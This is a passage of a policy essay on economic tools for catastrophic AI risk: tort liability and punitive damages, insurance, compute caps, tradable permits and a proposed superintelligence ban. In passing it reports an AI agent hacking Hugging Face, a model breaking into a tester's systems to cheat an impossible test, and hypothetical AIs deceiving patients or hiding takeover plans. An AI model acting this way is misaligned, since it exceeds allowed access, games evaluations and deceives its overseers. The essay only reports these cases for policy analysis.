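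This is a large part of why Weil favours liability for AI. On AXRP he said that the companies have most of the expertise and even they don't really know how to build safe systems, so he doesn't want to depend on officials to write the right rules. He used to campaign for carbon taxes, but he thinks a tax fits AI less well because two models of the same size, unlike two tonnes of carbon dioxide, can differ greatly in the harm they do.

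### When the company can't pay

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Economists use the term "judgment-proof" for someone who can't pay what a court would award. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School found in 1986 that such people take too little care and are too willing to do dangerous things. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because much of what the insurer paid out would cover damages they could never have paid themselves.

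Even the richest AI companies could not pay for the damage from a big enough disaster. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a 2026 example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage while Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to prevent catastrophes if prevention costs them money now. Anthropic's value has probably risen since, but even $2 trillion would cover less than half the damage.

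Losses on this scale have happened without AI. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion, which a company worth $800 billion could pay.

Baker thinks Ball's "little incentive" can be made more precise. He assumes that the company would fail once it owed about half its market value, or $400 billion, since much of the rest is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the attack has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected damage is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $40 million. Baker also assumes that the first money spent on safety does the most good. His figures fit a rule in which every $20 million cuts the risk tenfold. The company would then spend $13.3 million on safety, leaving more than $100 million of expected harm,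 mostly to others. If it had to bear the full damage, it would spend $35.2 million, leaving $8.7 million of expected harm.

Weil describes three "uninsurable risks", cases in which courts can't make a company pay: human extinction, after which nobody could sue; a disaster that stops the legal system from working; and a disaster that does more damage than any insurer or company could cover.

### Weil's proposal

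Tort law lets people sue for injuries that don't come from a broken contract. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes changing it in two ways and adding a requirement to carry insurance.

The first change is to what an injured person must prove. Today, someone injured by an AI system will usually have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. That is difficult if nobody knows which precaution would have worked. Courts also consider only a narrow range of choices in negligence cases. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a smaller car would have sufficed. Similarly, a court would not usually ask whether a developer should have released its model at all.

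Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts already do this for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which remain risky even when done carefully. Weil thinks courts could add the training and release of unpredictable AI systems to this category without stretching the doctrine very far, though he doesn't expect them to do it unprompted. If one company builds a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it, a court could hold each strictly liable if its own step was abnormally dangerous. In many states the victim could then collect the full amount from any one of the liable companies and leave them to divide the cost.

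A real example came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had breached several other services. The stolen data seem to have been fairly harmless, mostly answers to a test of hacking ability, but Porcaro points out that the next target could be more sensitive. He would use the same legal doctrine to decide who pays.

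Strict liability alone would make OpenAI pay for the damage its agent did, which was probably small, but not for how much worse things could have gone. Weil's second change deals with that through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI does harm that a company can pay for, in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, he would add the expected cost of that catastrophe to the damages. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk while it still could.

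Finally, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have to agree to the policy before the developer could train or release the system. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and set the cover accordingly, instead of granting or refusing a licence.

### The formula

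Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages that each injured person would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is this person's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the total expected harm from uninsurable risks, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
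- CP is this person's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total harm that the developer should have expected to compensate people for.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far the precautions that would prevent this person's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of these elasticities over all the injuries.

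Weil's example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives some people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. He supposes that releasing the AI carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, as before, N is $80 billion.

To illustrate the formula, suppose that the AI's deception causes $150 million of injuries and that a scheduling fault that gives some patients the wrong dose causes another $50 million. Making the AI more honest would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, while fixing the scheduling fault would reduce it much less.

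| Cause of injury | Ordinary compensation | Elasticity | Punitive damages per $1 million of injury | Total punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | $150 million | 1 | $500 million | $75 billion |
| Scheduling fault | $50 million | 0.2 | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Both | $200 million | 0.8 on average | $400 million on average | $80 billion |

A deceived patient with $1 million of injuries would receive $80 billion × (1/200) × (1/0.8), or $500 million. This enormous windfall is meant to make the developer pay $80 billion in total, the same as under a perfect risk tax. Because of the elasticities, most of the money goes to the injuries most like a catastrophe, so the developer gains most by preventing those.

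The formula works poorly when the small accident was itself unlikely. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he then suggests calculating it from the harm the system actually did, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after the accident. Suppose the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. If CT is the actual $200 million, the developer pays $80 billion one time in ten, so it expects to pay $8 billion, a tenth of the harm it risked. If CT is the expected harm of $20 million, the punitive damages come to $800 billion. The developer then expects to pay the correct $80 billion, but damages that large would bankrupt most companies.

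Punitive damages can therefore run into the judgment-proof problem too. With a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, N would be $8 trillion, more than any company could pay. Weil accepts that the scheme breaks down when the risk is very high. It could still deter developers better than ordinary damages do, because a board would fear a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy much more than a one-in-a-million chance.

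### Hanson's fixed formula

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a simpler version in 2023. He called it "foom liability", after a slang word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. His damages depend on a checklist of eight warning signs, such as whether the AI improved itself, deceived people, stole property or fought its owners for control. The formula is

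damages = (H + M) × F^k

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, F is a fixed multiplier greater than 1, and k is the number of signs that helped to cause the harm. A legislature would choose M and F.

If F is 3 and the clinical trial shows three of the signs, the developer pays 27 times the $200 million of harm, or about $5.4 billion if M is small. A fourth sign would triple the bill, but the bill would be the same whether the chance of extinction had been one in a million or one in a billion.

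Hanson wanted his formula to leave judges and juries less discretion. Weil told AXRP that the formula strikes him as fairly arbitrary because it weights every sign equally, and that many of the signs are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether an AI that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counts. He would rather estimate the right quantity badly than measure a loosely related one more precisely. Filan, his interviewer, suggested spending a year on an easy-to-apply checklist that approximates Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea and said that a legislature could write it into law, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to design it yet.

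### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Under ordinary liability, the government doesn't have to estimate risk, but Weil's punitive damages require someone to estimate N even though the catastrophe didn't happen.

Weil suggests starting by testing the model. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system could take that route and the probability that it would if it could. If these are 1% and one in 10,000, the combined risk is one in a million. The sum of these risks is a minimum for N, because evaluators will miss some routes. The jury would have to ignore hindsight. An accident can be evidence of what the developer should have known, but it also makes a later catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it.

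Rival experts would testify and the jury would choose between them, as juries already do when they value pain and suffering. Weil argues that juries don't need to be accurate, as long as they aren't biased in one direction. If some juries say $40 billion and others say $120 billion, a developer that considers the two amounts equally likely still plans for $80 billion.

This argument works less well when estimates differ by factors of a thousand. Suppose half of all juries believe an expert who says the risk is one in a million, and half believe an expert who says one in a billion. The developer's expected payment is about $40 billion, almost all of it from juries that believed the first expert. That is half of what the developer should pay if the first expert is right, and hundreds of times too much if the second is. There is no obvious reason for such errors to cancel out.

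Weil also argues that regulation requires even more knowledge, because a regulator must know how large the risks are and what to do about them. A regulator does need that much knowledge to write a complete set of safety rules, but not to require cheap precautions that clearly help.

### Accidents that don't happen first

The scheme depends on near misses, which a developer can try to avoid without becoming any safer. If the developer in the example prevents half of the injuries but doesn't reduce the risk of extinction, the remaining patients share the same $80 billion. Weil intends this, since only a lower N reduces the total. But if the developer prevents every injury, there are no lawsuits and it pays nothing. It might do this by training the AI never to deceive trial patients, without changing the AI's general tendency to deceive people. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this. The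 weight on elasticity helps steer effort towards the right injuries, but it can't help if there are no injuries to sue over.

Some catastrophes might also come without a smaller accident first. Filan suggested that the scheme applies mainly to AIs that are bad enough to do harm but not capable enough to get away with it. Weil replied that an AI might not care about being caught if its only goal was to get the result of its clinical trial, or might try to seize power too early and fail. He also said that the scheme doesn't need any near misses to happen, as long as developers think one would probably come before a catastrophe. But he conceded that some kinds of disaster may have no near misses and that other policies would have to deal with those.

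The Hugging Face breach supports both men's arguments. An advanced agent did real but limited damage before any catastrophe, as Weil expected. But the developer didn't notice for days, so a more capable agent might have left no basis for a lawsuit. Porcaro notes that in the same month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that one model had tried to break into the institute's own systems to find answers to an impossible test. Small accidents of this kind now seem fairly common. Whether they would come before the disasters that worry people most is much less clear, since an AI that planned to take over might avoid small offences because they would give it away.

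### Developers who don't believe in the risk

Liability can only influence a developer that expects to be held responsible. A developer that thinks the chance of disaster is zero will ignore the threat of an $80 billion penalty. Filan raised this problem, and Weil admitted that liability alone would not solve it. Weil relies on compulsory insurance, because a sceptical developer would still have to convince an insurer that the risk was low, and an insurer's business depends on not underestimating risks.

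This works only if the insurer has to cover punitive damages. If its policy covered only ordinary compensation, it would take into account the $200 million of injuries but not the $80 billion. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should feel the punishment. A law that adopted Weil's scheme would need to make an exception to those rules.

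Insurers can also make the same mistake as everyone else. If a system looks safe to every expert and then kills everyone, no liability rule would have prevented those deaths. Weil said only an outright ban would deal with that case, and he doubts governments could enforce one worldwide.

### Changing the law

Punitive damages would need a much larger legal change than strict liability. American courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Courts have also never based punitive damages on harm that might have happened but didn't. The US Supreme Court has set a constitutional limit too, and has said that they should rarely be ten times the compensation or more. In the clinical trial example, they are 400 times the compensation.

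Weil makes an economic argument for dropping the requirement of malice. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the times when a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in four sues, each one who does should receive damages of four times the harm, whether or not the wrongdoer was malicious. Weil extends the idea to catastrophes that nobody could sue over. But courts didn't adopt it even for ordinary cases, and Weil expects them to ignore his version too. Many lawyers think that punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, so punishing a company that was careful seems wrong to them.

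He puts more hope in state legislatures, which can override judges' decisions. With a statute, developers would know in advance what penalties a risky release could bring, instead of waiting for years of court cases to find out. That notice might also answer some of the constitutional objection.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in a 2024 article that tort law should only fill the gaps that safety regulation leaves. Weil would accept some regulation, but he wants to rely much more on liability. His main concern about regulation is that judges might bar lawsuits against companies that followed the rules, so he would have every AI safety law state that it doesn't replace tort law. Both sides agree that courts should be able to punish developers for dangers that regulators overlooked. They disagree about systems that regulators have approved, where Weil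 would still make the developer pay for harm.

### What insurers will cover

Weil's plan depends on insurers being willing to cover AI. He told AXRP that the largest policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, a five-hundredth of the damage in Ball's example. At $10 million a life, a policy of that size would pay for 1,000 deaths. American juries tend to award less than $10 million for a death, partly because the damages leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil thinks courts should correct this. In his paper, he puts the limit of what is insurable at $1 trillion, but he would start with a much lower limit and raise it if developers show that they can buy more cover. Punitive damages would account for the risk above the limit.

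So far, insurers have been cautious. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the large American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, produced similar exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

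Existing lawsuits help explain the caution. Anthropic settled a copyright claim for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in history, and similar cases against other developers continue, according to the economics website EconoFact. A single claim of that size would use up 15% of a $10 billion policy, even with no physical harm.

Smaller firms have begun to sell specialist cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, offers insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI tools that malfunction, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, sells insurance for AI agents alongside safety audits. Insurers could learn how to inspect AI systems by selling these policies, which would help Weil's plan. But the policies mostly cover ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information, which happen often enough for insurers to price them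 from experience.

In its filing for a stock-market listing in autumn 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI could do, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover an incident on that scale, as reported by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. If a law required more coverage than anyone would sell, it would work as a ban until insurers agreed to sell that much.

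Insurers sometimes price disasters that have never happened. After the September 11 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. That would give insurers useful practice and cost little. But it's easier to estimate the damage from a described attack than the chance that it will happen, and an insurer needs both to set a premium.

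Some proposals would raise more money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used since the 1990s to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a trust for three years. The developer pays them 8% a year on top of the interest the trust earns. If an AI disaster of a defined kind happens, the trust pays the $1 billion to the victims and the investors lose their money. Otherwise the investors get it back. Investors would demand more than 8% from a developer they thought careless, so safer developers would pay less.

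Such bonds could add to the cover that insurers are willing to sell, but the whole market for catastrophe bonds is worth only tens of billions of dollars. Their rates would also be no useful guide to the chance of extinction, because an investor who expected everyone to die would gain nothing by demanding a higher rate. Nobody would be left to collect or spend the money.

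## The case for limits instead of prices

Taxes and damages put a price on risk and let the developer decide how much to create. A government could instead set the amount itself by capping or banning a risky activity. Even Krier, who would let AI agents bargain over most things, wants the state to ban actions that create catastrophic risks. Economists have debated for decades when a limit works better than a price, and most start from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

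### Weitzman's comparison

If a government knew everything, it could achieve the best amount of pollution either by ordering companies to stick to that amount or by setting the tax at which they would choose it themselves. Weitzman pointed out that both methods need exactly the same information. They differ only when the government is unsure of something. A limit then fixes the amount of the activity, whatever that costs, while a tax fixes the price of one more unit, and the amount may turn out higher or lower than the government wanted.

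One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offers a price for planes, the airlines that can spare them most cheaply will come forward, but they may supply too few, and people will die. Ordering airlines to supply the planes wastes some money but gets the right number.

Suppose an AI developer is doing risky research, and the government expects that after 60 units of computing, one more unit would be worth $4 billion to the developer. It expects that value to fall by $1 billion for every 10 further units. The first 50 units are harmless, but the harm from one more unit then rises to $4 billion at 60 units and $8 billion at 70. The best amount is 60 units, where the expected value and the harm of one more unit are equal, and the government can aim for it with a limit of 60 units or a tax of $4 billion a unit.

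Now suppose the research is worth either $1 billion more or $1 billion less per unit than the government thought. The developer still runs 60 units under the limit, but runs 70 or 50 under the tax. The table compares the tax with the limit, again leaving out the tax payments.

| Value of the research | Units under the tax | Change in developer's gain | Change in harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
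| Higher than expected | 70 | +$45 billion | +$60 billion | –$15 billion |
| Lower than expected | 50 | –$35 billion | –$20 billion | –$15 billion |

The limit is $15 billion better either way. But if the harm from one more unit rose only gently, from $3.8 billion at 50 units to $4.2 billion at 70, the tax would be $4 billion better in both cases. In one, the 10 extra units would earn $45 billion and do $41 billion of harm. In the other, the developer would give up $35 billion to avoid $39 billion of harm.

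Weitzman's formula gives the same answers:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

- Δ is the advantage of the tax over the limit. If it is negative, the limit is better.
- σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of what it costs the developer to give up one more unit.
- C″ is how fast that cost rises as the developer gives up more units.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of giving up one more unit changes. It is negative, because each further cut prevents less harm than the one before.

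In billions of dollars, σ² is 1 and C″ is 0.1 in both examples. With steep harm, B″ is –0.4, so Δ is –0.3 divided by 0.02, or –15, which favors the limit. With gentle harm, B″ is –0.02 and Δ is 4, which favors the price. The limit does better whenever the harm from one more unit changes faster than that unit's value to the developer.

### Does catastrophic risk fit the rule?

Weitzman assumed that the government's errors about cost are fairly small and unrelated to its errors about harm. He also assumed that the government cannot revise its choice for a while.

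The last of these seems realistic for AI, since models improve faster than legislatures act, but the first does not. Nobody knows within a factor of two what the next generation of models will be worth, so the formula can suggest which method is better but not by how much.

The errors about profit and harm are probably related, too, because a model that turns out more capable than expected is likely to be both more profitable and more dangerous. A tax lets developers do more research when it is most profitable, which is a mistake if that is also when it is most dangerous. In the example with gentle harm, suppose that whenever a unit of research is worth $1 billion more than expected, it also does $1 billion more harm. The 10 extra units now earn $45 billion and do $51 billion of harm, so the tax is $6 billion worse than the limit. Weitzman covered this case in a footnote.

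A catastrophe can do enormous harm without making the harm curve steep. If every release adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the tenth does about as much expected harm as the first, roughly $80 billion, and a tax works well. The same is true of climate change. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that economists favour a carbon tax because a few years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each extra tonne does about the same damage.

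The marginal harm curve is steep if the danger jumps once AI reaches some level of capability and the government has a rough idea where that level is. If the government thinks the jump is equally likely anywhere between 50 and 100 units, each unit in that range adds the same expected harm and the curve is flat again. So the case for a limit depends on either some evidence about where the danger starts or the link between profit and danger.

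Weitzman thought that planners unsure of both curves would often prefer limits anyway, because a wrong price can lead to a much larger error in quantity. In the example, a $1 billion error in the price changes the developer's research by 10 units, because each further unit is worth less to the developer than the last. If that value fell only a tenth as fast, the same error would change the research by 100 units. The value may fall about that slowly for developers who believe that the winner of the race takes nearly everything.

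### Why adoption should start slowly

In Weitzman's model the government chooses once, but a government could also wait and learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be dangerous.

In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. A disaster may happen. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one. The damage grows with the technology's power, since a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

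In one of the paper's examples, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and they start out equally good. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is between one and five times what a sector produces, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back to the old technology.

A sector should switch when the extra output this year is worth more than the chance of a disaster this year multiplied by the lasting loss. Switching gains nothing at first. As years pass without a disaster, the new technology becomes more productive than the old one, and the estimated chance of danger falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. On these figures, no sector should switch for about 18 years. About 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40, starting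 with those that would do the least damage.

If a disaster would do a lot of damage, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. When the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. This is because the possible damage grows faster, and a short delay takes little away from benefits that will keep growing for a very long time.

Companies that bear only part of the damage switch too early. A tax could correct this completely if each sector had its own rate, equal to the expected harm that sector does to others. But the government may not know enough to set hundreds of rates, and a single rate can't change the order in which sectors switch.

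Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Suppose a disaster at a platform using AI would do damage worth five times the platform's output, and the platform would bear 1.5 times its output. A disaster at a factory using AI would do damage worth three times the factory's output, and the factory would bear twice its output. Factories should adopt AI first because the total damage would be smaller relative to their output. Under any single tax rate, though, platforms would adopt it first because they would bear less damage relative to their output than factories would. A rate high enough to delay platforms would delay factories even longer.

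A restriction can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. The government lets low-harm sectors choose freely whether to adopt it and bars the others until a set date, when it will know more. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone, and find that a restriction and a tax together work better than either alone.

Their model fits disinformation or job losses better than extinction. An AI model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whichever industry buys it, so the restriction would have to apply to kinds of AI models instead of sectors. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. That is doubtful for AI, and twenty years without a disaster from weak systems would be poor evidence about a much stronger one. They describe their work as a first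 attempt and admit to huge uncertainty about the right numbers, so the 40-year and 60-year figures are best read as illustrations.

### A cap with a tax beneath it

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Felipe Calero proposes a cap and a tax on the same activity. He isn't sure that anyone should slow AI down, and his plan is for a government that has seen strong evidence of catastrophic risk or sees AI starting to improve itself faster than society can adapt.

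He would limit the computing power that each company can use for research and development in a year. Below that cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with use, starting at a threshold high enough to exempt small firms. A separate cap on each training run would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model.

Calero gives no rates, so suppose the cap is 100 units a year. The first 40 units are untaxed, and the tax on each further unit rises steadily to $3 billion at the cap. A startup using 10 units pays nothing. A large company stops at 70 units if one more would be worth $1.5 billion to it, because the tax on that unit is also $1.5 billion. If better algorithms later make the 80th unit worth $2 billion, the company moves to 80. It cannot go past 100, however much it is willing to pay.

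He matches each part to a kind of harm, much as Weitzman's rule would. The cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as an AI that escapes control or helps build a terrible weapon. The tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adjust. The combination also has some support in theory. Weitzman noted in 2018 that a price with a floor and a ceiling on the quantity should work better than a pure price or a pure limit, since each is a special case of the mixture.

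Calero targets research because he thinks most improvements in algorithms come from it. Final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research computing, although he concedes that this figure comes mainly from one laboratory in one year. He opposes a freeze on building data centres, like the one Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed in a March 2026 Senate bill. A freeze would slow harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous research, and those uses include scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

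Calero also argues against a short pause. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Chips and algorithms keep improving during such a pause, so a developer can build a much stronger model as soon as it ends. Calero calls this stored-up progress an overhang. He would rather slow development for years when safety work is most useful, which is when researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones. A cap that rises gradually also lets developers use some of the stored-up progress along the way.

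The plan also rewards safety by giving a higher cap to a company that persuades the regulator it can manage faster progress. This could be a stronger incentive than a tax credit, because the laboratories are short of computing power.

Calero lists several ways around his own rules. A company could split in two to get two allowances, or record computing used for research as computing that serves customers. Inspectors could subtract the computing that serves customers from the company's total and compare the result with the research it declares, but that wouldn't catch a company that lies about its customers. Huge training runs are harder to disguise, which is partly why he wants a separate cap on them. A cap on each company would also hold back only the leaders, letting their rivals catch up.

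### Permits that companies can trade

A plain cap treats every company alike, even if one has far better uses for its computing than another. Weitzman mentioned a remedy in a footnote and credited it to the economist J. H. Dales. Under it, the government fixes the total and lets companies buy and sell shares of it.

Joel Christoph applies the idea to AI in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), an article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would cap the computing available for high-stakes training runs and require a permit for each unit. He bases the proposal on the carbon market that the European Union opened in 2005. The EU handed out too many permits at first and the price crashed, but it later tightened the cap, and the emissions the market covers have fallen by about 47%.

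Christoph's permits are weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would examine each developer, and one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Suppose a run uses 100 units and a permit costs $10 million. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need 50 permits and pay $500 million, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would need 200 and pay $2 billion. The careless developer would therefore spend up to $1.5 billion on safeguards to lower its multiplier to 0.5. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and some of the auction money would pay for inspectors in poorer countries.

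Weighting also loosens the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, 100 permits would allow 200 units of computing, which is acceptable only if the evaluators are right that those runs are half as dangerous. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* reaches a related conclusion about regulation in general, that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between permits reflects the expected benefit of each.

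Calero thinks carbon-style trading suits AI badly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, while a computation in a leading laboratory's research is not equivalent to one in a startup's. Trading would send permits to the highest bidder, which might be the company closest to a dangerous breakthrough. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and treats permits as one layer among several.

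It also matters how permits are handed out. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, which proposes such a market to make AI more efficient, reports that most large carbon markets give permits away so that companies won't move abroad. Some base the number on past emissions, which for AI would favour the companies that already use the most computing. Others base it on current output, so a growing company receives more permits. That can reward efficiency, but it would be a weak way to stop AI from growing past a dangerous point.

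Auctions avoid both problems. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario called Plan A, in which countries agree to cap their total production of computing power and robots and auction tradable permits. The public would receive the money as a dividend. Because companies would have to pay before building anything, the tax would be harder to evade.

### A limit of zero

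Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying it, and would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

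*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report by Cappelletti (2026), describes the bill's penalties and enforcement. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the bill's summary calls "the corporate death penalty". A federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek international agreements to prevent anyone else from building one. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

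In Weitzman's terms, zero is the right limit if even the first unit does more harm than good. The bill's supporters think this is true of superintelligence. A ban also means the government doesn't have to put a price on the loss of everything. Konya and colleagues could not do so when they considered an infinite tax.

But a ban needs a clear line between what is legal and what is not, and the bill's line is unclear. Besides superintelligence, it would outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' press release credited today's models with automating research. By that description, the ban would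 cover products already on sale, and people could face criminal charges for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

The word "greatly" is also hard to apply. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. A court would have to decide whether a doubling counts. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself, but Reason notes that the original text uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. A narrower ban would still need a test to distinguish AI that is improving itself from AI that is only helping its programmers.

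### What a limit can get wrong

A limit has to apply to something countable, and Calero and Christoph choose computing power because companies already meter it and bill for it. Such a limit is only as good as the link between computing power and danger. One practical advantage of limits over taxes is that compliance can be easier to check. Weitzman observed that it's hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of a mine but easy to check whether the owner has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an inspector who can't estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe might still be able to check that the developer tested the model before release.

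A limit set at the wrong level can cause large losses. In the example with steep harm, if the government has guessed the value of the research correctly, a limit of 80 units instead of 60 would add $160 billion of harm for $60 billion of research, a net loss of $100 billion. A limit of 40 would sacrifice $100 billion of research to prevent $20 billion of harm, a net loss of $80 billion. A tax could cause the same losses, because the developer would choose 80 units at a tax of $2 billion per unit and 40 units at $6 billion.

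Slowing research can add to the danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates the risk of each advance from the risk of living with AI at a given level. Suppose that AI at some level has a 0.5% chance a month of causing a catastrophe. If developers stay at that level for a year instead of six months, the chance rises from about 3% to about 6%. The delay is worthwhile only if safety research in the extra time cuts the risk by more than this increase. Delay also makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan cites the economist Joshua Gans, who finds that if people learn about a technology by using it, faster adoption is generally better.

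Gan's model compares two ways of finding more computing for safety research: taking it from customers or from the research that makes AI more capable. In a scenario where full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking it from customers early on cuts the chance to 51%, and customers lose about two months of service. Slowing capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. This result gives little support to a speed limit, but it assumes that customers could use all the computing that research no longer needs once AI reaches its peak. If they couldn't, or if research already took more than about 64% of a laboratory's computing, slowing research would improve safety with less sacrifice. According to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing doesn't serve paying customers.

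Strict limits also carry political dangers. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, argues that whoever ran a system to control the world's supply of AI chips would hold enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. Such a system would probably be more intrusive than the uranium controls to which supporters often compare it, because inspectors can monitor uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity, whereas AI chips do thousands of ordinary jobs. The author, who played a leading part in advising the US government on chip exports, searched for months and concluded that there is probably no technical way to identify dangerous uses without spying on everybody else.

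This objection is strongest against worldwide control of chips, and the author accepts milder measures such as some export controls. Calero's cap would apply to a handful of very large companies, which already track their own computing closely. But by his own account, the overhang makes a cap harder to enforce over time. As chips and algorithms improve, the forbidden level becomes cheaper to reach, which puts it within range of smaller companies and rival countries. A government that wanted to keep the limit for decades would have to monitor more and more people or raise the limit.

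## Can AI developers bargain with everyone they put at risk?

A government that taxes or caps AI may set the tax or cap at the wrong level. With bargaining, the developer and the people in danger would set the price themselves. In the example based on Weil's figures, releasing the model is worth $50 billion to its developer and does $80 billion of expected harm, so a deal to hold it back would leave the two sides $30 billion better off in total. Krier expects AI agents to make deals about noise and traffic almost free. But even if eight billion agents could meet and draw up a contract on AI risk for pennies, they would probably still fail to reach a deal.

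### Leaving others to pay

Suppose twenty people would each pay up to $10 for a developer to hold back a model, and the developer wants $75 to do it. Restraint is worth $200 to the group, so the deal is well worth making. But eight people can cover the price. If exactly eight split it equally, each pays about $9.38 and gains about $0.63, while the other twelve pay nothing and gain the full $10 each. All twenty therefore want the deal, but each would rather let others pay for it.

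Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier writers overlooked this problem. In a truly voluntary bargain, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then negotiate. The results in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

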